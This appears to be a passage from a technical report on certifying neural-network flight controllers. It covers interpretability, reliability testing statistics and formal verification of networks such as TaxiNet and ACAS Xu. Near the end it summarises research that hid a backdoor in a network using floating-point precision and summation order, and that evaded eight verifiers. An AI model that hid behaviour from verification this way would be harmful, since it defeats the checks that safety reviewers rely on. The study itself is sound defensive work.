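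These results favour small networks. A residual policy for the pitch hold, with perhaps five inputs, could plausibly have a useful generalisation bound and a fairly complete map of the conditions in which it fails. A camera network like TaxiNet could have neither at present, and its applicant would depend much more on having found the right causes of failure.

### Does anyone have to understand the network?

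Some engineers want an explanation of how a controller works as well as a map of its failures. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) holds that a controller "to be flown, certified or built upon must be explained". The explanation should identify which measurements the controller uses, what it does with them, and which physical mechanism its action exploits. The network itself may remain a black box if engineers can explain its behaviour afterwards. For example, they might check that it relies on sensors near the shock wave it is supposed to control, or that its logic matches that of a known conventional controller.

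Under EASA's objectives on development explainability in Issue 02, the applicant identifies the people other than users who need an explanation, states what each of them needs, and documents methods that provide it. EASA doesn't require an account of every weight. An applicant could argue that developers need only enough explanation to find and correct errors. The shadow experiment on TaxiNet arguably provided that without examining the network's internals.

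Other engineers would rather limit the consequences of errors. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that demanding perfect components is becoming untenable, and that engineers should instead calculate how far the combined imperfections can push the system from its intended path. If that distance is acceptable, the safety argument doesn't need to explain why any particular error occurs.

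The three Overarching Properties, which specialists from the FAA, NASA and industry developed as an alternative basis for approval, also emphasise consequences. *Intent* means that the defined behaviour is what people want, and *correctness* means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact, so unintended behaviour is allowed if it is harmless.

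Innocuity is awkward to apply to a network because the same weights produce the good and bad outputs, so nobody can separate the required parts from the rest. The applicant has to argue about behaviour instead, either by showing that every output the limiter lets through is harmless, or by finding the harmful outputs and showing that the aircraft never meets the inputs that cause them. The first argument doesn't require understanding the network, while the second is only as reliable as the applicant's map of which inputs cause harmful outputs.

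The strongest argument for explanation is that it can reveal errors that a map can't contain. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) examined a network that had learned to play Pong, a video game in which two bats return a ball. Training the network to have few, short connections revealed that it relied heavily on the position of the opponent's bat, which was a good guide to the ball's position because the opponent always followed the ball. The network would have done well in any number of tests against that opponent, but it would be unreliable against one that moved differently. Looking inside the network therefore gave the researchers a new parameter to vary, which they would not have found by running more tests against the same opponent. A flight controller could make the same mistake with two measurements that always agree in the simulator.

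### What interpretability research can supply

Explaining a controller this well is still unusual. According to the Pong study, explanations at the level of single units quickly lose their value as networks grow. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses tools from control theory to approximate a network by a linear system around one operating point, then calculates which internal patterns the inputs excite most and which affect the output most. This analysis is familiar to control engineers, but it describes the network only near that point. For the pitch hold, engineers would have to repeat it across the flight envelope, much as they do when they schedule gains, and it could still miss a sudden change between two points.

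Other researchers replace the network with something readable. *ORCAID* (2026) approximates learned policies with sets of rules and asks six language models to score how explainable the rules are. A high score indicates that the rules are easy to understand, but not that the network follows them in the rare situations that matter. An assessor would first want to know where the rules and the network disagree.

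*Case Study*, an older NASA and Boeing study by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, better shows what such methods can do for a realistic system. It recorded which units were active in a 24-layer centreline-tracking network as it processed 13,885 images, and looked for patterns that went with good or bad estimates. In one pattern, five particular units were all inactive. This pattern occurred in 1,792 images for which the network's estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centreline was within a metre of the truth. The part of the image that influenced those units most was the gap between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, as experts would expect. For a pattern that went with bad estimates, the most influential part of one image was a blue line, which probably caused the error. In another image no part stood out, perhaps because the image contained nothing useful.

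On 2,777 new images, the patterns for bad estimates were right somewhat more than 70 percent of the time. That is good enough to direct further testing, but a monitor based on them could raise a false alarm in up to three cases out of ten. The full network's structure was too complex for the available tools, so the researchers obtained proofs only for a much smaller network.

The search for an explanation sometimes fails. The interceptor's network kept swinging the rudder, and the researchers suspected that it was using the sideways motion as an air brake. They replaced the network's rudder control with a conventional damper, and the aircraft intercepted its targets about as often as before. The oscillation must therefore have served some other purpose, or none, and they never confirmed which. The experiment was still useful because it showed that, with the damper, the design no longer needed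 the network to control the rudder.

An authority could reasonably accept that answer without an explanation. It should demand more when a limiter still lets harmful outputs through, because the safety argument then relies on a list of parameters that may be incomplete. In that case, even partial explanations are worth requiring, mainly to find out what the tests have held constant.

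## Can testing show that failures are rare enough?

Engineers can check a failure rate by running the system and counting its failures. For the pitch hold, they would fly or simulate the aircraft with the network connected and record every time the nose strays too far. Runs from a failure search don't count, because the test hours have to resemble ordinary service.

### Three divided by the hours

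Suppose the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of completing *n* hours without a failure is then e^(−λ*n*). Testers look for the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

At any higher rate, the test would probably have exposed a failure. So *n* failure-free hours support, at 95 percent confidence, a claim that the rate is no worse than about 3/*n*. (The earlier figure of one large error in 670 reactor manoeuvres comes from the same rule, applied to 2,000 clean runs.)

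| Worst effect | Target per hour | Failure-free hours required | One aircraft flying nonstop | 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |

These are the best cases. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.

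If a justified authority limit reduces the worst effect of the network's errors from catastrophic to major, the required test hours in the table fall by a factor of 10,000, to 300,000. A hundred test rigs running in real time could finish these in about four months. The limiter and the baseline controller still have to meet the target for catastrophic failures.

### The argument that testing can't reach the strictest targets

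In 1993, two papers argued that cleverer testing cannot avoid this arithmetic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

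The two NASA researchers then examined possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to data from an experimental program and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. Finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have several versions of a program vote. Three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs would together fail about 10⁻⁸ times an hour if their failures were independent. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² an hour. Networks tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and Butler and Finelli show why testers can't easily measure how often this happens. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. If their failures were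 independent, they would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. Testers would most likely see no joint failure in a century of testing, and would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. For an assessor who starts with no opinion, the chance that a system with *t*₀ clean hours behind it will survive another *t* hours is

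*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000 hours, and about one chance in a million of running for another billion. An assessor can be highly confident after a short test only if they were nearly that confident before it.

A good development process adds only limited confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, the same reasoning puts its chance of succeeding in the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. This calculation assumes that somebody could tell whether the ten earlier products had met their targets.

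Neither paper denies that testing can establish modest reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extraordinarily reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, which never allowed an applicant to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A limiter on the pitch hold applies the same idea to a neural network.

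### Simulation at scale

Butler and Finelli thought that faster-than-real-time testing offered little for flight control, because a flight controller processes ten or more inputs a second and testing each input took about as long as processing it in operation. Computing has since become much cheaper. If 10,000 simulators each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. The car industry already simulates driving on a large scale. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with 20 million driven on roads.

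The number of hours is therefore no longer the main obstacle. But simulated hours can reveal a failure only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause it. If TaxiNet's simulator had never drawn shadows, 3 billion hours would not have revealed the network's failures on clear afternoons.

The true failure rate has two parts:

λ = λ_modelled + λ_missing

Simulation can tightly bound the first part. Only real flight hours count towards a bound on failures caused by something the simulator leaves out, and the 3/*n* rule applies again. A programme of 3,000 flight-test hours would bound the rate of these failures at 10⁻³ per hour, a million times the catastrophic target. Engineers may have good reasons, based on their knowledge of aircraft and weather, to think λ_missing is far smaller, but more simulation doesn't strengthen those reasons.

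**Importance sampling** reduces the number of simulated hours needed by simulating rare conditions more often than they occur in service and correcting for this afterwards. If a situation *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in service and testers draw it with probability *q*(*x*), each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure. Suppose the pitch hold fails whenever there is a severe gust, and only then, and such a gust occurs in one hour in a billion. If testers put one in every tenth simulated hour, each failure gets a weight of 10⁻⁸. After 10,000 hours they see about 1,000 failures and estimate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, with a sampling error of about 3 percent.

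But the "one in a billion" came from a model of gusts. If severe gusts are ten times as common as the model assumes, the failure rate is ten times as high, and the 3 percent doesn't reflect that. The estimate also omits any cause of failure that the testers never sample. Importance sampling greatly reduces the computation needed for simulation, but it makes the result depend even more on the simulator's assumptions about rare events.

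### Combining tests with prior evidence

Most assessors know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without assuming more than they know. For example, an assessor might state only that they are 90 percent confident that the system meets its engineering goal. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

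Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and *p* the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to claim. Zhao and colleagues prove that after *n* failure-free miles or hours, the lowest justifiable confidence in *p* is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In the worst case, a system that meets the goal barely meets it, and a system that misses the goal is only slightly worse than *p*, where testing is least likely to reveal the problem.

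They apply the formula to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million, while one who is 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

The same formula shows how much prior evidence could help in aviation. If the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the true rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰, the required test shrinks from 340,000 years to about 95,000, which is still far too long to run. If the target is 10⁻⁵ and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶, the test shrinks from 34 years to about nine and a half, which is a useful saving. At 95 percent prior confidence, the formula gives *n* = 0 in both cases, because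 the assessor already has the required confidence.

The case therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. For conventional software, assessors can sometimes argue that the program may have no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification this way. It supposes that assurance work gives some probability that the software has no faults, and that about 1,000 test flights add enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet. Operation during those months then justifies the next six with more aircraft. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, develop this kind of staged roll-out for autonomous vehicles. One drawback is that the first passengers fly before most of the evidence exists.

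A learned network loses much of this advantage. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that driving software built on machine learning can't be expected to be fault-free. Zhao and colleagues therefore look for prior confidence in simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning. In the pitch hold, the limiter would be such a subsystem.

Recent work has found several ways in which an assessor who tries to be cautious can still be too optimistic. For example, Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst-case belief depends on the question. The belief that gives the most cautious bound on a failure rate may not give the most cautious estimate of the chance of surviving the next 1,000 flights.

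Poor records cause a larger error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either miss a danger or intervene needlessly. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the log records which kind of mistake it was, regaining 95 percent confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions. If the log records only "failure", the calculated number is about a thousand times smaller. Based on the prior evidence, a reliable monitor might almost never make one of the two mistakes, so seeing that mistake is strong evidence against the monitor's reliability.

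The same paper examines the assumption that each decision is independent, which is doubtful for any controller. If the assessor allows for some doubt about this assumption, confidence first rises as decisions without failure accumulate, then falls back towards zero. It falls because an unreliable network would also produce a very long record without failures during long periods of easy conditions, such as thousands of hours of cruise in calm air.

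### Retraining and changes in use

All these calculations apply to one fixed set of weights. When a manufacturer retrains the network, the new version can fail in places where the old one worked, as TaxiNet did after extra training on the runway intersection. In the strict view, the count of failure-free hours then restarts at zero. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose network is replaced every year would log at most 3 million hours on each version, enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour but not the 10⁻⁷ target for hazardous failures.

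An assessor can carry over some of the old evidence by arguing that the new version is probably no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version of the car has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 percent confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor had 90 percent confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but has only the comparison as evidence for the new one.

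*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. The paper also counts retraining as a change of context but leaves its analysis to future work.

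A difference between test conditions and conditions in use can invalidate the inference even if the network is unchanged. Suppose the pitch hold completes 300,000 hours without failure, and this is used to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. If only 1 percent of those hours were in icing conditions, the 3,000 icing hours support a bound of only 10⁻³ per icing hour. On a route with icing 10 percent of the time, icing alone could therefore contribute 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, ten times the claimed total. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each situation, so an operator can recalculate the total for a new route, provided that the list of situations includes the ones that matter.

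### Do a network's errors have a failure rate?

Aviation mostly avoids these difficulties by not requiring a software failure rate. Engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware and rely on assurance levels to keep out design errors. Littlewood and Strigini recount that the people who wrote the airborne software guidelines examined methods for estimating error probabilities, found none that deserved enough confidence, and set no numerical requirement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, which is used in other industries, does recommend probabilistic testing, though it recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

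Littlewood and Strigini object to the exemption. They argue that if 10⁻⁹ comes from an analysis of how much risk passengers should bear, it has to cover every cause of a crash, including programming mistakes. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either right or wrong for each input, but note that inputs arrive at random, so errors still occur at some rate. In their view, nobody can measure that rate when it is very low.

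Assurance levels work by finding and removing errors. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer in testing, its developers trace the fault and fix it. A network's errors are arguably design errors too, since nothing breaks when a frozen network misreads a shadow, but its developers may well ship it knowing that it gets 0.5 percent of its test cases wrong. A rigorous process therefore can't support a claim that the network has no errors.

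The idea that failures without bugs form a separate category is older than today's neural networks. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) observed that an AI planning program could cause a system to fail even after its developers had removed every bug, and they treated the program's reliability as a probability. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, has a similar category called "functional insufficiency".

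The case for requiring a numerical failure rate seems stronger for networks than for ordinary code, since everyone involved expects a network to make some errors. The rate would add to the evidence about the development process. An authority could realistically demand both when a limiter keeps the worst effect at "major", where the target is 10⁻⁵. For a network that could cause a catastrophe, an applicant can't demonstrate the required rate by testing, and following the development process doesn't show that the dangerous errors are gone.

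## What can be proved about the network alone?

A test result covers one input. A proof can cover every input in a continuous range, including inputs that nobody has tried, as long as somebody can state what the network should do there. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, describe the task with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. If *X* is the set of inputs and *Y* the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is

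*N*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*

For the pitch hold, *X* might be the whole operational design domain and *Y* all corrections between −2 and +2 degrees.

A program called a verifier checks the claim and returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*), or no answer. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

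### A network with two units

Many networks are built from rectified linear units. Such a unit computes ReLU(*h*), which equals *h* when *h* is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with two of them,

*N*(*x*) = 0.5 ReLU(*x* + 0.5) − 0.5 ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

with *x* between −1 and 1, and suppose that its output must never exceed 0.6. A graph settles the matter. The output is zero up to *x* = −0.5, rises to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5, and stays there. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with hundreds of units and several inputs, so a verifier has to work from the formula.

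The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The first unit's output is between 0 and 1.5 and the second's is between 0 and 0.5, so *N* is between −0.25 and 0.75, which doesn't prove the limit of 0.6. The upper bound is too high because an output of 0.75 would need *x* = 1 in the first unit and *x* ≤ 0.5 in the second at the same time.

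Bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on *x*. If a unit's input *h* ranges from a negative value *l* to a positive value *u*, two straight lines enclose its output:

α*h* ≤ ReLU(*h*) ≤ *u*(*h* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

The verifier can choose any α between 0 and 1. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

*N*(*x*) ≤ 0.375(*x* + 1) − 0.5α(*x* − 0.5)

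With α = 0.75, the *x* terms cancel and the bound is 0.5625 for every *x*. This proves an upper limit of 0.6 but not one of 0.55.

The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at *x* = 0.5. On the left, the second unit is off and the first unit's output is at most 1, so *N* is at most 0.5. On the right, both units are on, and *N* = 0.5(*x* + 0.5) − 0.5(*x* − 0.5) = 0.5 exactly. The split helps only if the verifier keeps the linear terms so that they can cancel, because interval arithmetic on the right-hand piece still gives an upper bound of 0.75.

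| Method | Upper limit proved |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.75 |
| Split at 0.5, then intervals | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds with the best α | 0.5625 |
| Split at 0.5, keeping linear terms | 0.5 (the true maximum) |

### Exact methods and why they can be slow

The network is linear over the inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off units, so a verifier can easily find its maximum over those inputs. The difficulty is the number of patterns. Two units have four patterns, one of which is impossible here, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

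Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for a counterexample by fixing one unit at a time as on or off. When the linear constraints contradict one another, the solver abandons every pattern that begins that way. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver of this kind for deep networks. Mixed-integer programming instead gives each undecided unit a variable *z* that must be 0 or 1. With *a* for the unit's output, the constraints are

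*a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *h*, *a* ≤ *uz*, *a* ≤ *h* − *l*(1 − *z*)

Setting *z* = 1 forces *a* = *h*, and setting *z* = 0 forces *a* = 0. A general-purpose optimiser then searches for the largest network output.

Most leading tools now use branch and bound, which works like the split in the example. The tool computes linear bounds for the whole input set. If these don't settle the claim, it splits the set, or fixes a unit as on or off, and bounds each piece separately. It discards the pieces it has proved safe and keeps splitting the rest. Graphics processors speed this up by bounding thousands of pieces at once.

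No known verification method is fast on every network. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, note that verification is NP-complete even for small disturbances around a single input. It is this hard because a network can encode the puzzle of whether any true-or-false values satisfy a list of logical clauses. Let inputs *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is false only when *c* = 1 and the others are 0, and ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Adding *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input rules out values between 0 and 1, because this term is zero only at 0 and 1. The sum of all these terms can reach zero only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any given network's output stays above zero could therefore quickly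 solve every such puzzle, and no known method does that in time polynomial in the puzzle's size.

### The networks that current tools can handle

A trained controller needn't resemble a hard puzzle. An annual competition measures what verifiers can do in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on entries from eleven teams, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound with the adjustable slopes from the worked example. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent.

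| Network | Inputs | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu drone collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
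| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*(Results for α,β-CROWN.)*

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every claim about the largest network in the table but only 62 percent of those about vision transformers two thousand times smaller. Difficulty depends more on how many units the input set leaves undecided and what functions the network contains. The claims about VGG-16 concern small changes to particular photographs, whereas those about ACAS Xu cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed.

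Splitting accounts for much of the success on ACAS Xu. In Ladner and colleagues' competition, five tools that split proved all 139 true claims. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes but never splits, proved 54.

These results are encouraging for the pitch hold, because a residual policy with five numerical inputs and a few hundred units is about the size of an ACAS Xu network. Its manufacturer could therefore expect verification results that cover the whole operational design domain.

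### What a proof adds to a limiter

If a limiter clips the correction at 2.5 degrees, proving that the network's output stays within the same range adds little. The proof offers no protection against a broken computer, which can output anything, and it is harder to review than a few lines of clipping code. It does help if a coding error stops the limiter from clipping, because a network that is running correctly still can't produce a large command. But proofs are more useful for properties that a limiter can't enforce.

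**Sensitivity.** The small-gain condition depends on the network's Lipschitz constant *L*, which can be greatly overestimated by multiplying the amplification of each layer. For the two-unit network, that product is √2 × √0.5 = 1. The network is piecewise linear with slopes of 0, 0.5 and 0, so the true *L* is 0.5. If *L* had to be below 0.8, the network would meet the requirement, but the product would be too high to show it.

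**Direction.** A limiter doesn't check the direction of a correction. An applicant could try to prove that the correction is never nose-up when the nose is already more than 1 degree too high. This is an ordinary claim about the network's output range over part of its input domain. Monotonicity, meaning here that a larger pitch error never produces a smaller correction, is harder to prove because the verifier has to compare the network's outputs for two different inputs. It does this by analysing two linked copies of the network. VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating such claims, could not express this comparison directly until version 2.0 appeared in 2026.

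**Distance from a baseline.** For a network that replaces the baseline controller, the applicant may want to prove that its command never differs from the baseline's by more than a set amount. The pitch hold's rule, *K*ₚ*e* − *K*ᵈ*q*, is linear, so engineers can add it to the network as an extra layer that outputs the difference. The claim then becomes a range claim about that output. The taxiing benchmark in the table uses this method to compare a learned steering controller with a set of linear models, each with an allowance for error. Nine tools settled all 60 comparisons.

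This is much harder when the baseline is an optimiser, because its command has no simple formula to add. Alsmeier and colleagues relied on closely spaced training points instead.

### ACAS Xu: ten properties

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, is the most studied case of network verification in aviation. Once a second, it recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the drone is clear of conflict. No limiter can make this output safe, because limiting the size of a turn does not correct its direction.

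The original design looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for much existing avionics hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes. Each network has six layers of 50 units and handles one previous recommendation and one interval of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* points out that such tests can't rule out faulty behaviour somewhere in a continuous range of inputs.

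*Reluplex* defines ten properties that the networks should satisfy. For example, when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not report "clear of conflict". VNN-COMP checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 claims. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled every claim within a limit of about two minutes per claim, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

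A counterexample may not lead to a collision, because the drone might never encounter that input, or the recommendations in the following seconds might correct the error. An authority would want to know how often the property fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates one of the properties. These bounds depend on an assumed distribution of encounters, as a simulated failure rate does.

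A network can also satisfy all ten properties and still give poor advice in situations that none of them covers. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes the properties as a sanity check. In a newer VNN-COMP benchmark on monotonic behaviour, the tools found counterexamples to all 50 claims about ACAS Xu networks.

### Comparing the networks with the tables

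The tables are a much fuller specification. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables at 92 to 99 percent of the points where the table gives "clear of conflict", but at only 57 to 70 percent of those where it calls for a turn. Average accuracy hides this weakness because most states need no manoeuvre.

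Some of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong left turn instead of a weak one. *Reluplex* notes that the networks can sometimes outperform the tables, because their output varies smoothly while the tables jump from one grid point to the next. But an authority that had accepted the tables would need a new safety argument for every region where the networks differ from them.

The alternative is to correct the differences. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The researchers ran each network at every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The system checks this small table first and uses the network only if there is no entry. The networks were right at 99.65 percent of points in the horizontal system and 97.77 percent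 in the vertical one. With the corrections included, the horizontal system takes up 4.8 mebibytes and the vertical one 223. The researchers estimate that a pure table would need at least 4,096.

The combined system matches the original at every grid point. In flight, it rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, so the network never receives any other input, and checking every grid point is a complete proof. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* uses the same idea to check the ten properties. But the original table-based design interpolates between grid points, so the two systems can still give different advice for measurements that fall between them.

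The method also works only with few inputs. A pitch-hold network with five inputs, each divided into 50 levels, would have 312.5 million points to check. At 20 microseconds a point, roughly what Christensen and colleagues measured, this would take less than two hours. With ten such inputs, it would take about 60,000 years.

Christensen and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Damour and colleagues that covers the space between grid points. Damour's team divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check that the advice the network could give anywhere in each box was consistent with the table's. Boxes that failed this check went into the correction table. To keep the number of boxes manageable, they fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

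Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is needed. They store the tables' exact recommendations in decision diagrams, which save memory by merging repeated patterns. The diagrams need no correction table, and engineers can directly check properties of the complete decision logic. Where a complete table already exists, an applicant would have to explain what a network offers that exact compression doesn't.

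### Camera inputs have no complete specification

Few networks have such a table to compare against. Clavière and colleagues observe that engineers usually can't write a correct and complete specification for a network, because its expected behaviour is defined only by examples. With numerical inputs they can at least state partial requirements, since a condition like "the nose is more than 1 degree too high" is a range for one input. With images, nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values mean "the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline".

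Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which means that the output stays correct when every pixel of one image changes by no more than a small amount. Such a proof covers sensor noise on that image, but not the next image or the same scene in fog. Other proofs cover small camera movements. One VNN-COMP benchmark considers shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 claims and refuted six.

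The taxiing benchmark uses a generator, a second network that produces a runway image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that represent variations in the surroundings. Engineers join the generator to the controller and verify the pair, so the precondition is again a range of positions and headings. The result holds only for images that the generator can produce. If those images never included the aircraft's own shadow, for example, the proof would not cover the failures that shadows caused in TaxiNet.

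### Rounding in the deployed code

Verifiers usually reason about a network that computes with real numbers, whereas a flight computer rounds every result. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right can give 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to hide a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. They added a unit whose output depends on the precision of the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. Other versions reacted to the order of summation, and one of these changed its behaviour on the same graphics processor when the number of images processed together rose from 1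 to 10. They tried eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none detected the precision backdoor or the hardest of the order-based ones.

An honest manufacturer wouldn't build such a unit, but ordinary rounding errors, though tiny, still matter when a network's output comes very close to its limit. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 claims and refuted the other 16, while two other tools each produced 17 counterexamples. At least one claim therefore counted as both proved and refuted. The organisers penalised nobody, probably because their rule for borderline counterexamples tolerates a discrepancy of up to 0.0001 in the output.

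An applicant can allow for rounding error by proving a slightly tighter limit than required and showing that the error is smaller than the difference. Szász and colleagues add that bound propagation can be sound for deployed code if the code always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier matches the code's order, precision and rounding. A simple flight computer that runs one calculation at a time could meet this condition more easily than a graphics processor. The applicant also has to repeat the proof on the converted network that the aircraft will carry, as with the tests in EASA's W-shaped process.

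### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least one result that the organisers judged incorrect. This count includes both false proofs, which are dangerous, and invalid counterexamples, which mostly waste time.

The organisers can't easily detect a false proof. They check each reported counterexample by running it through the network, but they accept a claim of proof unless another tool refutes it. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 claims were true, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its answers may be wrong. The benchmark's designers removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. Another tool, SobolBox, samples the inputs, searches near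 the most extreme outputs, and reports that a claim holds if it finds no violation. It doesn't attempt a proof, yet it received full marks on the taxiing benchmark.

Two tools can also interpret the same claim differently. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026), the first version of the VNN-LIB language had no precise syntax or semantics, and it relied on a network file format whose definition is informal and keeps changing. Version 2.0 gives the language a formal syntax and semantics, so a reviewer can establish exactly what a tool was asked to prove.

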